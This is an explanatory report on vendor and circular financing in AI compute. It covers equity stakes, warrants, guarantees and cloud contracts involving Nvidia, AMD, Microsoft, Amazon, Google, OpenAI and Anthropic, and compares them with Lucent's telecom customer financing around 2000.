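# Vendor financing in AI compute, and what a correction would do to safety spending

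## What is vendor financing, and what makes it circular?

In vendor financing, a supplier lends to a customer, invests in it or guarantees its debts, and the customer uses the money or credit to buy the supplier's product. Carmakers do this when they lend to car buyers. In artificial intelligence, the suppliers of computing power ("compute") are chipmakers, above all Nvidia, and the cloud companies that put the chips in data centres and rent them out. Their customers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

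In circular financing, money or credit that a supplier gives a customer returns to the supplier as purchases. Often the supplier also holds a stake in the customer. The term overlaps almost entirely with "vendor financing", but people who say "circular" usually have the ownership stake in mind, and usually mean it as a criticism.

This financing matters for AI safety because some of the companies that receive it also do a good deal of the work of testing AI systems and making them safe. In a correction (a large, lasting fall in the prices of AI shares or debt, or in the supply of capital to AI companies), they could have less to spend on everything, including safety work. Filings and official reports document the financing well, but there is much less evidence on how losing it would affect safety work.

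### Who pays whom

In *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, the economics writer Smith (2025) describes a supply chain in which chipmakers sell to cloud providers, who sell to AI companies. Payment runs the opposite way. OpenAI pays Microsoft for compute, and Microsoft pays Nvidia for the hardware.

A fuller version has five kinds of company in it. At the customer end stands the frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A lab collects fees from its users and raises further money from investors and lenders. It rents compute from a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company that runs its own data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) or from a neocloud, a younger company such as CoreWeave or Nscale that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out. Behind either of these there may be a data-centre developer, which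 puts up the building and leases it to the cloud company. And the chipmaker sells the chips that go inside. (The roles blur in practice. Google designs chips, rents them out and trains frontier models.)

A rising share of data-centre construction is funded by long-term debt and by arrangements that accounting rules do not record as debt, according to *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, also from the BIS, describes the common arrangement. Several sponsors put equity into a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own assets and borrow against them. The vehicle borrows privately and buys or builds the data centre. The hyperscaler typically holds only a minority stake, but it also signs a long lease or agrees to take the capacity, and it may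 add guarantees. Lenders are willing to fund the vehicle because the hyperscaler is a rich tenant that has promised to pay rent.

A chipmaker that doesn't help finance a sale is paid when the chips ship, and after that it has no direct stake in whether anyone uses them. The neocloud's lenders have to wait years for the rent to come in, and the rent depends on the lab, which depends on its users and investors. When the chipmaker provides financing, it has to wait for its money too.

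### What the supplier stands to lose

The supplier's place in the queue for repayment depends on the form of the financing. With a loan, the supplier can lose what it lent, less whatever it recovers from the customer's assets, and the most it can gain is the interest. An equity stake ranks behind every lender, so it is usually worth nothing in a bankruptcy, but the amount it can earn has no limit.

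A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price, sometimes close to zero. A supplier can take a warrant on the customer's shares as an extra in a deal, so it loses little if the warrant turns out to be worthless. It can also give the customer a warrant on its own shares, as the chipmaker AMD did with OpenAI in 2025. That amounts to a discount paid in shares. The supplier pays no cash, but its existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company, and the discount costs them more as the share price rises.

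In a guarantee, the supplier promises a lender that it will pay if the customer cannot. Much of the appeal is that guarantees cost nothing on the first day, but any payment can later come due all at once. A residual value guarantee is narrower, because the supplier pays only the shortfall if an asset turns out to be worth less than an agreed minimum. For example, if a chipmaker guarantees that a batch of used chips will sell for at least $6 billion and they sell for $4 billion, it owes $2 billion.

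A supplier can also promise to buy whatever compute a neocloud cannot rent to others, as Nvidia did for CoreWeave in a $6.3 billion agreement. Unlike a guarantor, the supplier gets something for its money, though only compute that nobody else wanted at the time. Leasing works somewhat like this, because a chipmaker that leases its chips to a lab still owns them. As Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, the chipmaker therefore bears the loss of value as the chips age and may get them back when no one wants them.

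The vendor's backing is often worth more to the customer than its cash. Kahn reported that start-ups financing data centres had often paid as much as 15% interest, against 6% to 9% for a company like Microsoft, and that OpenAI and CoreWeave could borrow at rates closer to Microsoft's once Nvidia stood behind them. On $10 billion of debt, a fall from 15% to 8% saves $700 million a year. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities whom Kahn quoted, compared Nvidia's backing to having your parents co-sign the mortgage. *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026) describes the same effect in Amazon's and Alphabet's investments in Anthropic, which paid for compute directly and also made other investors more willing to put money in.

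### Where the circle comes from

In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve described circular financing as a combination of these forms, credit support and ownership, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Chipmakers often guarantee the residual value of chips that serve as collateral, so that smaller computing and AI companies can borrow to buy them. Chipmakers and hyperscalers also often take equity stakes in the same companies. The Fed concluded that the big companies may be far more exposed to a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest.

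The combination is worse than either half because the losses come together. If a chipmaker owns part of a neocloud and has also guaranteed its debts, and the neocloud fails, the chipmaker loses its stake, pays out on the guarantee and loses a customer, all in the same quarter. Until then, the guarantee would not have shown on the chipmaker's balance sheet. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the Fed as saying that such arrangements let strong companies support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets". The $3 trillion is the Fed's total for leases not yet begun, guarantees and take-or-pay contracts (under which a buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it) at seven large companies. It is not a measure of vendor financing, since much of it is ordinary rent and purchase commitments, and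 the Fed cautioned against comparing it with debt.

Other definitions are broader or narrower. The BIS's 2026 annual report, as relayed by Fortune (2026), described hyperscalers taking stakes in labs that commit to buying chips or compute from them for years. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard* (2026) highlighted the same report's description of chipmakers doing this, and the BIS's fear that borrowers could pledge one asset several times. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) counts any investment, loan, lease or payment as circular if the recipient then buys from the company that provided it.

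*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), another BIS bulletin, is the most careful count of such deals. It identifies 972 investment relationships among 1,246 AI companies between 2021 and 2025, and classes a relationship as circular if the investor and target also traded with each other at any point in those years. By that definition, 16.1% of the deals between AI companies were circular, and these made up 46.4% of the money. In 64% of the circular relationships, the investor was the supplier, which is vendor financing in the plain sense. In the rest, the customer funded its supplier or the two sold to each other.

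The 46.4% probably overstates how much money the suppliers themselves put in, because Frost and colleagues had to count a whole funding round even if only one of several investors traded with the target. On the other hand, their data cover only equity and debt, so they leave out guarantees that no one has called on.

### A $10 billion example

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab. The deal values the lab at $100 billion, so the chipmaker gets a tenth of it. The lab spends the whole $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $2.5 billion to make. (The numbers are invented, and leave out taxes, interest and the chipmaker's other costs.)

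The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, but its cash has fallen by $2.5 billion. It paid $10 billion for the customer's shares, got $10 billion back for the chips, and spent $2.5 billion making them. It now holds shares priced at $10 billion. Their price minus the $2.5 billion fall in cash equals the $7.5 billion of profit, so the entire profit on the sale consists of shares in the customer.

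An investor who checks the cash-flow statement may still miss this, because the sale adds $7.5 billion to operating cash flow, while the share purchase appears separately as a $10 billion outflow under investing.

Now let the lab either triple in value to $300 billion or fail completely. If it triples, the tenth is worth $30 billion and the chipmaker is $27.5 billion ahead. If it fails, the chipmaker writes off $10 billion, and since it had already booked $7.5 billion of profit, its true loss over the whole affair is $2.5 billion, the cost of making the chips. Here is how that compares with other ways of paying for the same chips, assuming that a failed lab leaves nothing for anyone to recover:

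| How the lab pays for the chips | Chipmaker's cash after the sale | Final position if the lab succeeds | Final position if the lab fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| With its own money | +$7.5bn | +$7.5bn | +$7.5bn |
| With the chipmaker's equity investment | −$2.5bn | +$27.5bn | −$2.5bn |
| With a loan from the chipmaker | −$2.5bn | +$7.5bn, plus interest | −$2.5bn |
| With a bank loan that the chipmaker guarantees | +$7.5bn | +$7.5bn, plus any fee | −$2.5bn |

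In the guarantee row, the chipmaker loses the same amount when the lab fails as it would have lost on a loan, but until then its cash looks the same as it would after an ordinary sale.

Vendor financing costs the chipmaker much more when chips are scarce than when they are plentiful. If the chips in the equity deal would otherwise have gone unsold, the deal is a very good one. The chipmaker risks $2.5 billion for a chance at $30 billion, and comes out ahead on average if the lab has better than a one in twelve chance of tripling in value. But if another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same chips, the chipmaker gave up a certain $7.5 billion profit, and the lab needs better than a one in three chance of tripling for the deal to be worthwhile.

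The main argument that vendor financing is sound business is that a supplier with a high margin can afford to back a customer that a bank would turn away, because each dollar of finance costs the supplier much less than a dollar. The supplier may also know more than the bank. Frost and colleagues noted that a supplier can watch how intensively a customer uses its product and how fast the customer is growing, which outside lenders mostly cannot. Baker, who is critical of these deals, said there is nothing wrong with a big company investing in a promising start-up that happens to buy from it.

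The same margin makes a supplier's investment weaker evidence of what the customer is worth than an equal investment from an outsider. In the example, the chipmaker bought shares at a price that valued the lab at $100 billion. If it had chips to spare, it would have broken even with the lab worth $25 billion, while a pension fund that paid cash for the same shares would have lost three quarters of its money. Other investors who follow the supplier's lead may therefore be following someone with much less to lose.

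It also makes demand harder to judge. Suppose the chipmaker's other customers buy $100 billion of chips this year, the same as last year. The $10 billion financed sale then makes revenue grow by 10%. To grow 10% again next year, with the other customers still flat, the chipmaker would need $21 billion of financed sales. This need not be fraudulent. Vendor financing differs from round-tripping, which Smith illustrated with two start-ups that secretly agree to buy advertising from each other so that both look busy. In vendor financing, the customer gets real chips and the supplier takes a real risk. But an order paid for with the supplier's own money shows only that the supplier expects someone to want the chips later. Lucent and other telecom equipment makers expected similar demand when they financed their customers in the late 1990s.

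The outcome depends on whether enough money comes in from outside the circle, ultimately from people and businesses paying to use the models. Real deals usually draw in some outside money early. Kahn cited a New Street Research estimate that each $10 billion Nvidia put into OpenAI would bring Nvidia $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. At the example's margin, a chipmaker that collected all of that would be $16.25 billion ahead in cash even if its shares in the lab later became worthless. But to the extent that the other $25 billion comes from investors and lenders instead of users, the chipmaker has passed most of the risk to them.

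## What happened when telecom suppliers financed their customers?

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local phone service in the United States to competition, and hundreds of new carriers started up. They had to build networks before they could earn much from them. According to MIT Technology Review, these companies had little capital and no profits and could not afford Lucent Technologies' equipment, so Lucent lent them the money to buy it. Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, was then the world's largest maker of telecom equipment. Its rivals, including Nortel and Cisco, made similar loans.

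### Competing on credit

In 1998 Leslie Rogers, who ran customer finance for Lucent in North America, told an industry conference that Lucent expected carriers to repay its loans, an expectation that had apparently shocked Lucent's own sales team. RCR Wireless' *Vendors Under Constraints to Fund Carriers* reported that so many carriers wanted supplier credit that suppliers were using it to win their business. By 2001 some customers would not consider a bid without long-term financing, according to Lucent's annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2001). Some suppliers gave customers up to nine years to repay, Treasury & Risk (2001) reported.

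Lucent could often record the whole sale as revenue when it delivered the equipment, though the cash might take years to arrive. It first had to be reasonably sure of collecting the debt, and it considered, among other things, whether it could sell the loan to a bank or another investor. Such loans are easy to sell in a boom, so the optimism that led investors to fund the carriers also helped suppliers record revenue from the sales they financed.

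Lucent's financing commitments stood at $7.2 billion in March 2000, about 19% of the previous fiscal year's sales, according to the investment bank Lehman Brothers, cited in the magazine CFO. Six months later they came to $8.1 billion. Customers had drawn $2.0 billion of this (including loans from other lenders that Lucent had guaranteed) and could draw another $3.9 billion at any time. The remaining $2.2 billion was not yet available.

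Most of the carriers' money came from sources other than their suppliers. *Financing of Publicly-Traded "New Economy" Firms in the United States* (Antoniewicz, 2001), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, covers US carriers with low credit ratings or none. In the first half of 2000, these carriers were raising money at a rate of nearly $45 billion a year, up from $4 billion in 1995. Bonds supplied the largest part, and the rest came from new shares and from loans, mostly from banks.

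Investors then became less willing to buy the bonds, after several carriers defaulted and the expected growth in earnings did not appear. By November 2000 risky telecom bonds yielded 12 percentage points more than safe debt, up from about 5 points a year earlier. The weaker carriers raised 60% less from bonds in the second half of 2000 than in the first, and their shares lost half their value over the year. Antoniewicz estimated in April 2001 that in the worst case these carriers would run out of cash in about two quarters.

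As a result, the same customers stopped ordering from equipment makers and stopped repaying them, but could still draw on credit they had already been promised. Lucent cut its total commitments to $5.3 billion in the year to September 2001, but the amount customers had drawn rose from $2.0 billion to $3.0 billion.

### The Winstar loan

Winstar sold phone service and was building a broadband network. Its dealings with Lucent are unusually well documented because they ended in a 21-day trial with 39 witnesses. *In re Winstar Communications* (2009), the ruling by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts the trial judge's findings.

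In October 1998 Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line, secured on nearly everything Winstar owned. In return, Winstar agreed to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that. By May 2000 Winstar had borrowed about $1.2 billion, which it then repaid in full with a $1.15 billion bank loan and money raised from shareholders and bondholders. If Lucent had stopped financing Winstar at that point, the deal would be a good example of vendor financing working, because Lucent had sold a lot of equipment and outside investors had paid for it.

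But Lucent wanted to keep the customer, so in the same month it opened a second credit line. Winstar could now owe up to $1 billion at any one time, and Lucent had a claim on fewer of its assets. Two clauses in the agreement mattered later. If the debt passed $500 million, Lucent could serve notice on Winstar to refinance it. And if Winstar's banks lent it more, Winstar had to use the extra money to repay Lucent.

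Lucent was under pressure to report growing sales every quarter, and Winstar helped it do so. In the last month of a quarter, Winstar bought on average eight times as much from Lucent as in other months. Some of the goods never left Lucent's warehouse. In September 2000, at the end of its fiscal year, Lucent proposed that Winstar buy $25 million of software. Within nine days the proposal had grown about fivefold. Winstar eventually paid $135 million, though the judge found that less than $20 million of the software was of any value to Winstar. So that Winstar could pay, Lucent agreed to give it credits that came due before the bill did. Lucent dated the credits after the end of the quarter so that it could book almost the whole deal as revenue immediately. It later conceded that this accounting was improper.

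These purchases pushed Winstar's debt over the $500 million threshold. A refinancing notice would have alerted everyone that Winstar was in trouble, and the judge found that Lucent withheld the notice until someone else had put in new money. Siemens, a Lucent competitor, lent Winstar $200 million through the bank loan in December 2000, and Winstar wired $188.2 million to Lucent the day the money arrived.

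Early in 2001, Lucent refused to pay about $62 million it owed a Winstar subsidiary for work on the network. Winstar missed about $75 million in interest payments, filed for bankruptcy on April 18 and sued Lucent for $10 billion (Gregson 2001, *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing*). Winstar still owed Lucent $700 million, according to Treasury & Risk. Eight years later, the appeals court ruled that the two companies had not dealt at arm's length and that Winstar's bankruptcy trustee could recover $188.2 million from Lucent.

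Lucent's defence was that it had only driven a hard bargain with a customer that wanted to stay on good terms. This has some merit, since Winstar also benefited from the relationship and the judge thought Winstar's own conduct was at times "no less questionable". But a bank with $500 million at risk would have had every reason to stop Winstar from spending $135 million on software it did not need, whereas Lucent was selling that software.

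Winstar's weakness appears to have been visible at the time. The finance professor Cecilia Ricci told eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* that three hours with Winstar's balance sheet in 2000 had convinced her that it could not survive. She had warned publicly about reckless telecom lending that summer, before the defaults began, which supports her account. Cisco had nevertheless lent Winstar $500 million as well.

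### What it cost the suppliers

Lucent's sales began to suffer when it became choosier about lending to customers. Its revenue in the last quarter of 2000 was $5.84 billion, 26% less than a year before. Lucent's finance chief, Deborah Hopkins, named the more selective lending as one of several reasons, according to Internet News' *10000 jobs cut at Lucent*. Internet News' *Lucent Makes $780 Million Correction* reported that the chief executive, Henry Schacht, gave the same reason for an expected fall in sales, along with weak new carriers and lower spending by established ones. Neither executive said how much the change in lending affected sales, but some of Lucent's earlier revenue had evidently depended on its willingness to lend.

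The next three years were much worse, as Lucent's two filings show. (The second is the *Management's Discussion and Analysis* in its annual report for fiscal 2003.)

| Fiscal year to September | Change in revenue | Charge for bad debts and customer loans | Customer loans and guarantees drawn | Share of these that Lucent had provided for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −26% | $2.2bn | $3.0bn | 70% |
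| 2002 | −42% | $1.3bn | $1.1bn | 86% |
| 2003 | −31% | $0.2bn recovered | $0.4bn | 94% |

Together the three declines cut Lucent's revenue by about 70%. Its net charge for bad debts was about $3.3 billion, most of it from the customer-financing programme. Three projects, including Winstar and the Australian start-up One.Tel, accounted for $1.3 billion of the $2.2 billion charged in the first year.

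The bad-debt charge made up only about 11% of the $19.9 billion that Lucent lost before tax on its continuing business in fiscal 2001. Restructuring and written-down assets cost $11.4 billion. Vendor financing arguably caused some of those costs too, because Lucent had built factories and hired people to serve customers who could buy only on credit, but the share is hard to estimate.

The loans also made it harder for Lucent to borrow. Standard & Poor's cut its debt to junk in June 2001, citing the weak loan portfolio as one reason, according to Peterson's Euromoney article *Vendor finance: the accidental credit investors*. After the downgrades, Lucent could no longer issue commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies use for everyday needs. It had planned to sell many of its customer loans to banks but now faced having to keep them longer, while its own borrowing became more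 expensive.

Lazonick and March (2010) judge in *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies* that Lucent was on the brink of bankruptcy between 2001 and 2003. At its peak in fiscal 1999, Lucent had revenue of $38.3 billion and 153,000 employees. By their count, it had revenue of $8.8 billion and 29,800 employees in fiscal 2006, partly because it had sold or spun off whole divisions. Alcatel took it over in December 2006.

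Other suppliers had smaller commitments. The investor Tunguz puts Nortel's at $3.1 billion, of which $1.4 billion was outstanding, and Cisco's at $2.4 billion. Nortel set aside $300 million for bad debts in June 2001. IT World Canada's *Telecom equipment giants rethink the value of vendor financing model* reported that one of Nortel's customers, the network builder Metromedia Fiber, defaulted on an $8.1 million interest payment. Cisco had lent to some of the same carriers that later failed, but it could afford the losses. It had so much cash after the crash that it could offer customers loans at 0% interest, according to Information Age's *No money no problem?*. In the same magazine's view, aggressive lending in Europe had brought both Lucent and Nortel close to disaster.

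According to Peterson, the consulting firm McKinsey found that the nine largest equipment makers had about $25 billion at risk in vendor financing. Kevin Buehler of McKinsey thought the lending was somewhat rational, because the suppliers were competing for the next generation of equipment sales. In his view, the mistake was that very few had set aside enough money for the losses they should have expected. Unlike banks, equipment makers do not have to hold capital against bad loans.

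### Capacity swaps

Carriers also made deals with each other that looked circular, called capacity swaps, which people often confuse with vendor financing. In a swap, two carriers sell each other the right to use part of their networks, usually for many years. The best-known users of swaps were Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, and Qwest, which had a large fibre network in the United States.

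Suppose two carriers each sell the other 20 years of network capacity for $100 million. The payments cancel out, so neither carrier gains any cash. But if each books its sale as revenue immediately and spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, each reports $100 million of revenue and only $5 million of expense in the first year, for a profit of $95 million (ignoring what it cost to build the network).

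A swap could make business sense. A company with a cable across the Atlantic might need routes inside the United States, and trading for them was cheaper than building them. But carriers also swapped capacity that neither had much use for, in order to report growth. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Qwest of fraudulently recording more than $3.8 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2002, some of it from swaps. Qwest paid $250 million to settle, without admitting or denying the charge. Global Crossing had gone bankrupt in January 2002.

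Unlike vendor financing, an even swap involves no credit. The harm fell on the carriers' investors, because they took the reported revenue as a sign that customers were filling the networks.

### Three causes of the crash

Supplier credit, overbuilding and fraud all contributed to the collapse. No study seems to divide the losses among them, but the available figures give a rough idea of their relative size.

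Overbuilding was by far the largest factor. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied internet traffic at AT&T Labs, estimated that carriers had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and another $50 billion elsewhere. (TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes the figures from The Economist.) Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed that internet traffic was doubling about once a year, while much of the industry believed at the time that it was doubling about every three months.

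Traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years. If it doubled every 100 days, it would grow almost 2,000-fold. A carrier that believed traffic was doubling every 100 days could lay far more fibre than it needed and still worry about running out.

In *Off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, Odlyzko (2010) pointed to a US Department of Commerce paper from April 1998 as a source of the belief. That paper attributed the 100-day figure to UUNET, one of the largest companies carrying internet traffic. But in a later message, Odlyzko added that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not the amount of traffic.

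A false forecast can't be the whole explanation, though. Global Crossing assumed in its business plan that demand would double each year, which was about right. But it wrongly assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special fibre, cable-laying ships and permits, and so many of them built cables that it ended up with far too much competition. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), an economic history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, emphasises changes in technology and regulation, which set off the boom and made the future of the market very hard to predict.

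Suppliers had $25 billion at risk in customer financing, an eighth of the $200 billion of unnecessary networks. The two figures overlap because supplier loans paid for some of those networks, and the suppliers did not lose the full $25 billion. Supplier credit therefore probably did not cause the telecom crash, but it let some of the weakest carriers build more than they otherwise could have and made the suppliers' sales look healthier than they were. When the crash came, companies like Lucent had bad loans on top of a collapse in orders.

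The accounting fraud at Lucent was smaller still. Tunguz cites the SEC's finding that Lucent misstated $1.148 billion of revenue in fiscal 2000, about 3% of the $33.6 billion he gives for that year. Some of this had nothing to do with customer loans. For example, Lucent counted $452 million of equipment shipped to distributors as revenue before they had sold it. In the Winstar software deal, however, Lucent used its power as a lender to get the order and then booked the revenue improperly.

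Some carriers committed far larger frauds, above all WorldCom, which owned UUNET. Fraud of this kind hid how few paying customers there were, so investors probably kept funding the networks for longer, though the fraud did not create the surplus of fibre.

### What became of the fibre

When a carrier failed, its network usually survived. Lenders and shareholders took the loss, and another company bought the cables for much less than they had cost to lay. Occasionally the supplier kept the network. Lucent had almost finished building a network for One.Tel when that company collapsed in May 2001, and in November One.Tel's liquidator agreed that the network belonged to Lucent. Most of the big networks went to other carriers, sometimes through several mergers. By 2017 the company now called Lumen owned Qwest's former network and most of Global Crossing's.

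There is little evidence for the common claim that it took at least a decade to fill the fibre from the boom. Carriers were using only 2.7% of the fibre in 2002, according to one widely repeated figure. If that is right, and if traffic had kept doubling every year, demand would have caught up in a little over five years. But engineers kept finding ways to send more data down each strand, so carriers needed fewer strands than this estimate implies. In May 2005 the Wall Street Journal still ran the headline "Why the glut in fiber lines remains huge", which Lazonick and March list among their sources.

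Much of the fibre laid around 2000 may never have carried any traffic, because better fibre came on the market before anyone needed the older kind. Carriers had commonly buried four conduits at a time and pulled fibre through only one. At least some of them later ran newer cable through the other three, which saved them from digging again.

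## How do equity stakes, warrants and cloud deals return money to the supplier?

Lucent financed its customers mainly with loans. In many of the largest AI deals, the supplier uses shares instead, so the customer has nothing to repay if its business does badly. Chipmakers have bought shares in labs and given their own shares to labs. Cloud companies have bought large stakes in labs that agreed to rent data centres from them for years.

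### Nvidia's investment in OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI would install enough Nvidia systems to draw at least 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of ten nuclear reactors. Nvidia would pay over several years, as OpenAI's data centres came into operation, according to Newsio (2025).

Spread evenly, that is $10 billion for each gigawatt. New Street Research estimated that each $10 billion invested would bring Nvidia $35 billion in sales. On that estimate, Nvidia would have funded a little under 30% of its own sales, and OpenAI would have needed another $250 billion from elsewhere over the whole deal. Paying in stages protected Nvidia, because it could stop investing if OpenAI stopped building. The stages also made the investment much like a discount, since OpenAI would get the money only as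 it installed Nvidia's products.

But the companies had signed only a letter of intent, which did not commit them to the plan. In November Nvidia warned its shareholders that there was "no assurance" of a final agreement, and in December its finance chief, Colette Kress, told a conference that there still wasn't one (Fortune, 2025). At the end of January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had broken down after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that weekend that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider funding rounds one at a time (Fortune, 2026). By 20 February the companies had dropped the plan, and Nvidia was to put $30 billion into OpenAI's next funding round (eWeek, *Nvidia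 and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet*, 2026). The round closed on 31 March.

Nvidia invested 70% less than planned, but the change in conditions matters as much. Under the plan, its investment would have depended on how much capacity OpenAI had built. In the March round, Nvidia bought shares alongside other investors, without that condition. OpenAI may well spend the money on Nvidia's chips anyway.

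This makes OpenAI somewhat safer in a correction. It doesn't have to give back the $30 billion if the market falls, whereas Nvidia could have withheld the later stages of the $100 billion. But OpenAI has to find the other $70 billion elsewhere if it still wants to build everything in the plan.

Nvidia took on more risk per dollar by investing before it had made the sales, but it can afford to lose the money. It reported net income of $65.3 billion for the three months to October 2026, more than twice what it put into OpenAI. Its larger promises to OpenAI are lease guarantees, which it had halved from $250 billion by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* (2026).

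### AMD's warrants

On 5 October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025) describes the warrant as "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign a supply agreement. RTÉ reported that AMD had 1.62 billion shares outstanding, so the warrant covers about a tenth of the company.

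OpenAI has to earn the shares in batches. According to AMD's securities filing, the first batch vests (becomes OpenAI's to claim) after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and OpenAI gets all 160 million shares only if it buys six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach targets that rise to $600 for the last batch. Even then, OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial conditions before it can use the warrant. AMD removed those conditions and the vesting schedule from the public version of the contract. OpenAI loses the right to any shares it hasn't earned by 5 October 2030.

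AMD's shares closed at $164.67 on the last trading day before the deal, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake*. Here is what the full warrant would be worth at that price and at the highest target:

| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Value per gigawatt bought |
|---|---|---|
| $164.67 | $26.3bn | $4.4bn |
| $600 | $96.0bn | $16.0bn |

The exercise price totals only $1.6 million, so the table leaves it out. The figure in the first row is too high, because OpenAI can't earn the last batch until the shares reach $600.

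If a gigawatt of AMD's chips costs $35 billion, as New Street's estimate implies for Nvidia's, six gigawatts would cost $210 billion. The warrant would then amount to a discount of 13% at the lower share price and 46% at the higher one. If AMD's chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, which seems likely, the percentages are higher.

If AMD's share price reached $600, its other shareholders would have little reason to object. Their 1.62 billion shares would have gained about $705 billion, compared with the $96 billion that went to OpenAI. AMD limited its cost by agreeing to give OpenAI a large amount only if its share price rose a lot.

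The same design gives OpenAI the smallest discount when money is hardest to raise. If AI shares fall and AMD's share price misses its targets, OpenAI gets fewer AMD shares, and each one is worth less. It would then pay closer to full price for its later chips, when investors would probably also be less willing to fund it.

The shares can also help pay for the chips directly. OpenAI may sell them on the open market and spend the proceeds on the next gigawatt of chips. The ordinary stock-market investors who bought the shares would then be paying for part of AMD's sales.

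AMD made nearly the same deal with Meta in February 2026. According to Boardroom Alpha, it covers another 160 million shares and another six gigawatts, with the same top share-price target of $600. If both customers earn all their shares, AMD will have to issue about a fifth as many new shares as it had when it signed with OpenAI.

### Discounts and investments in a supplier's accounts

US accounting rules treat most payments from a supplier to its customer as a price cut. If a chipmaker sells $10 billion of chips and gives the buyer $1 billion, in cash or in its own shares, it reports $9 billion of revenue. If the $1 billion is instead a fair price for something separate that the buyer provides, the chipmaker reports the full $10 billion.

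AMD's warrant falls under the general rule because AMD gets nothing for it except the order. AMD and OpenAI also agreed to treat it as a sales discount for tax. AMD has to estimate the warrant's value on the day it granted it, then deduct that value from revenue gradually as it delivers the chips. It normally doesn't increase the deduction if its share price later rises. So if the shares reach $600, AMD could hand over $96 billion of shares while deducting less than $26.3 billion from revenue, assuming it based its estimate on the share price just before the deal.

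An equity investment like Nvidia's usually falls under the exception because Nvidia gets shares in the lab. It can therefore report its sales to OpenAI at full price. If a supplier pays $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion, it should treat the extra $2 billion as a discount and reduce its revenue by that amount. But nobody knows exactly what shares in a private lab are worth. The best evidence is usually the price other investors paid in the same round, and those investors may have been following the supplier.

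Two deals that help a customer equally can therefore produce different revenue for the supplier. This gives the supplier a reason to buy the customer's shares rather than give away its own, though it may also buy them because it expects the customer to do well.

### Cloud companies and the labs that rent from them

Microsoft and OpenAI have the oldest of these arrangements. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2025, and for years it was OpenAI's only cloud provider. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the companies announced that Microsoft held about 27% of it, a stake they valued at about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and in return Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. Microsoft's percentage stake has probably fallen since, because OpenAI issued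 new shares in the March 2026 round.

The terms of Anthropic's deals are much better documented, because it went public in November 2026 and had to publish many of its contracts. Amazon had invested $18 billion by then. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), this consisted of $8 billion of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), bought between 2023 and 2025, and two $5 billion purchases of non-voting shares in the second quarter of 2026. Google had invested about $23 billion and added $10 billion when Anthropic listed, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%.

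In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft in turn buys chips from Nvidia, so money circulates among all three companies. A year later, Anthropic's minimum payment to Microsoft had grown to $47.2 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, 2026).

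| Cloud company | Investment in Anthropic | Anthropic's minimum purchases | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18bn | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn |
| Google | About $33bn | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn |
| Microsoft | Up to $5bn agreed in 2025; $1bn paid at the listing | $47.2bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | $7.1bn |

These are take-or-pay contracts. Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Under the Microsoft contract, Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. The table leaves out a further $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's own AI chips that Anthropic expects to use between 2028 and 2031.

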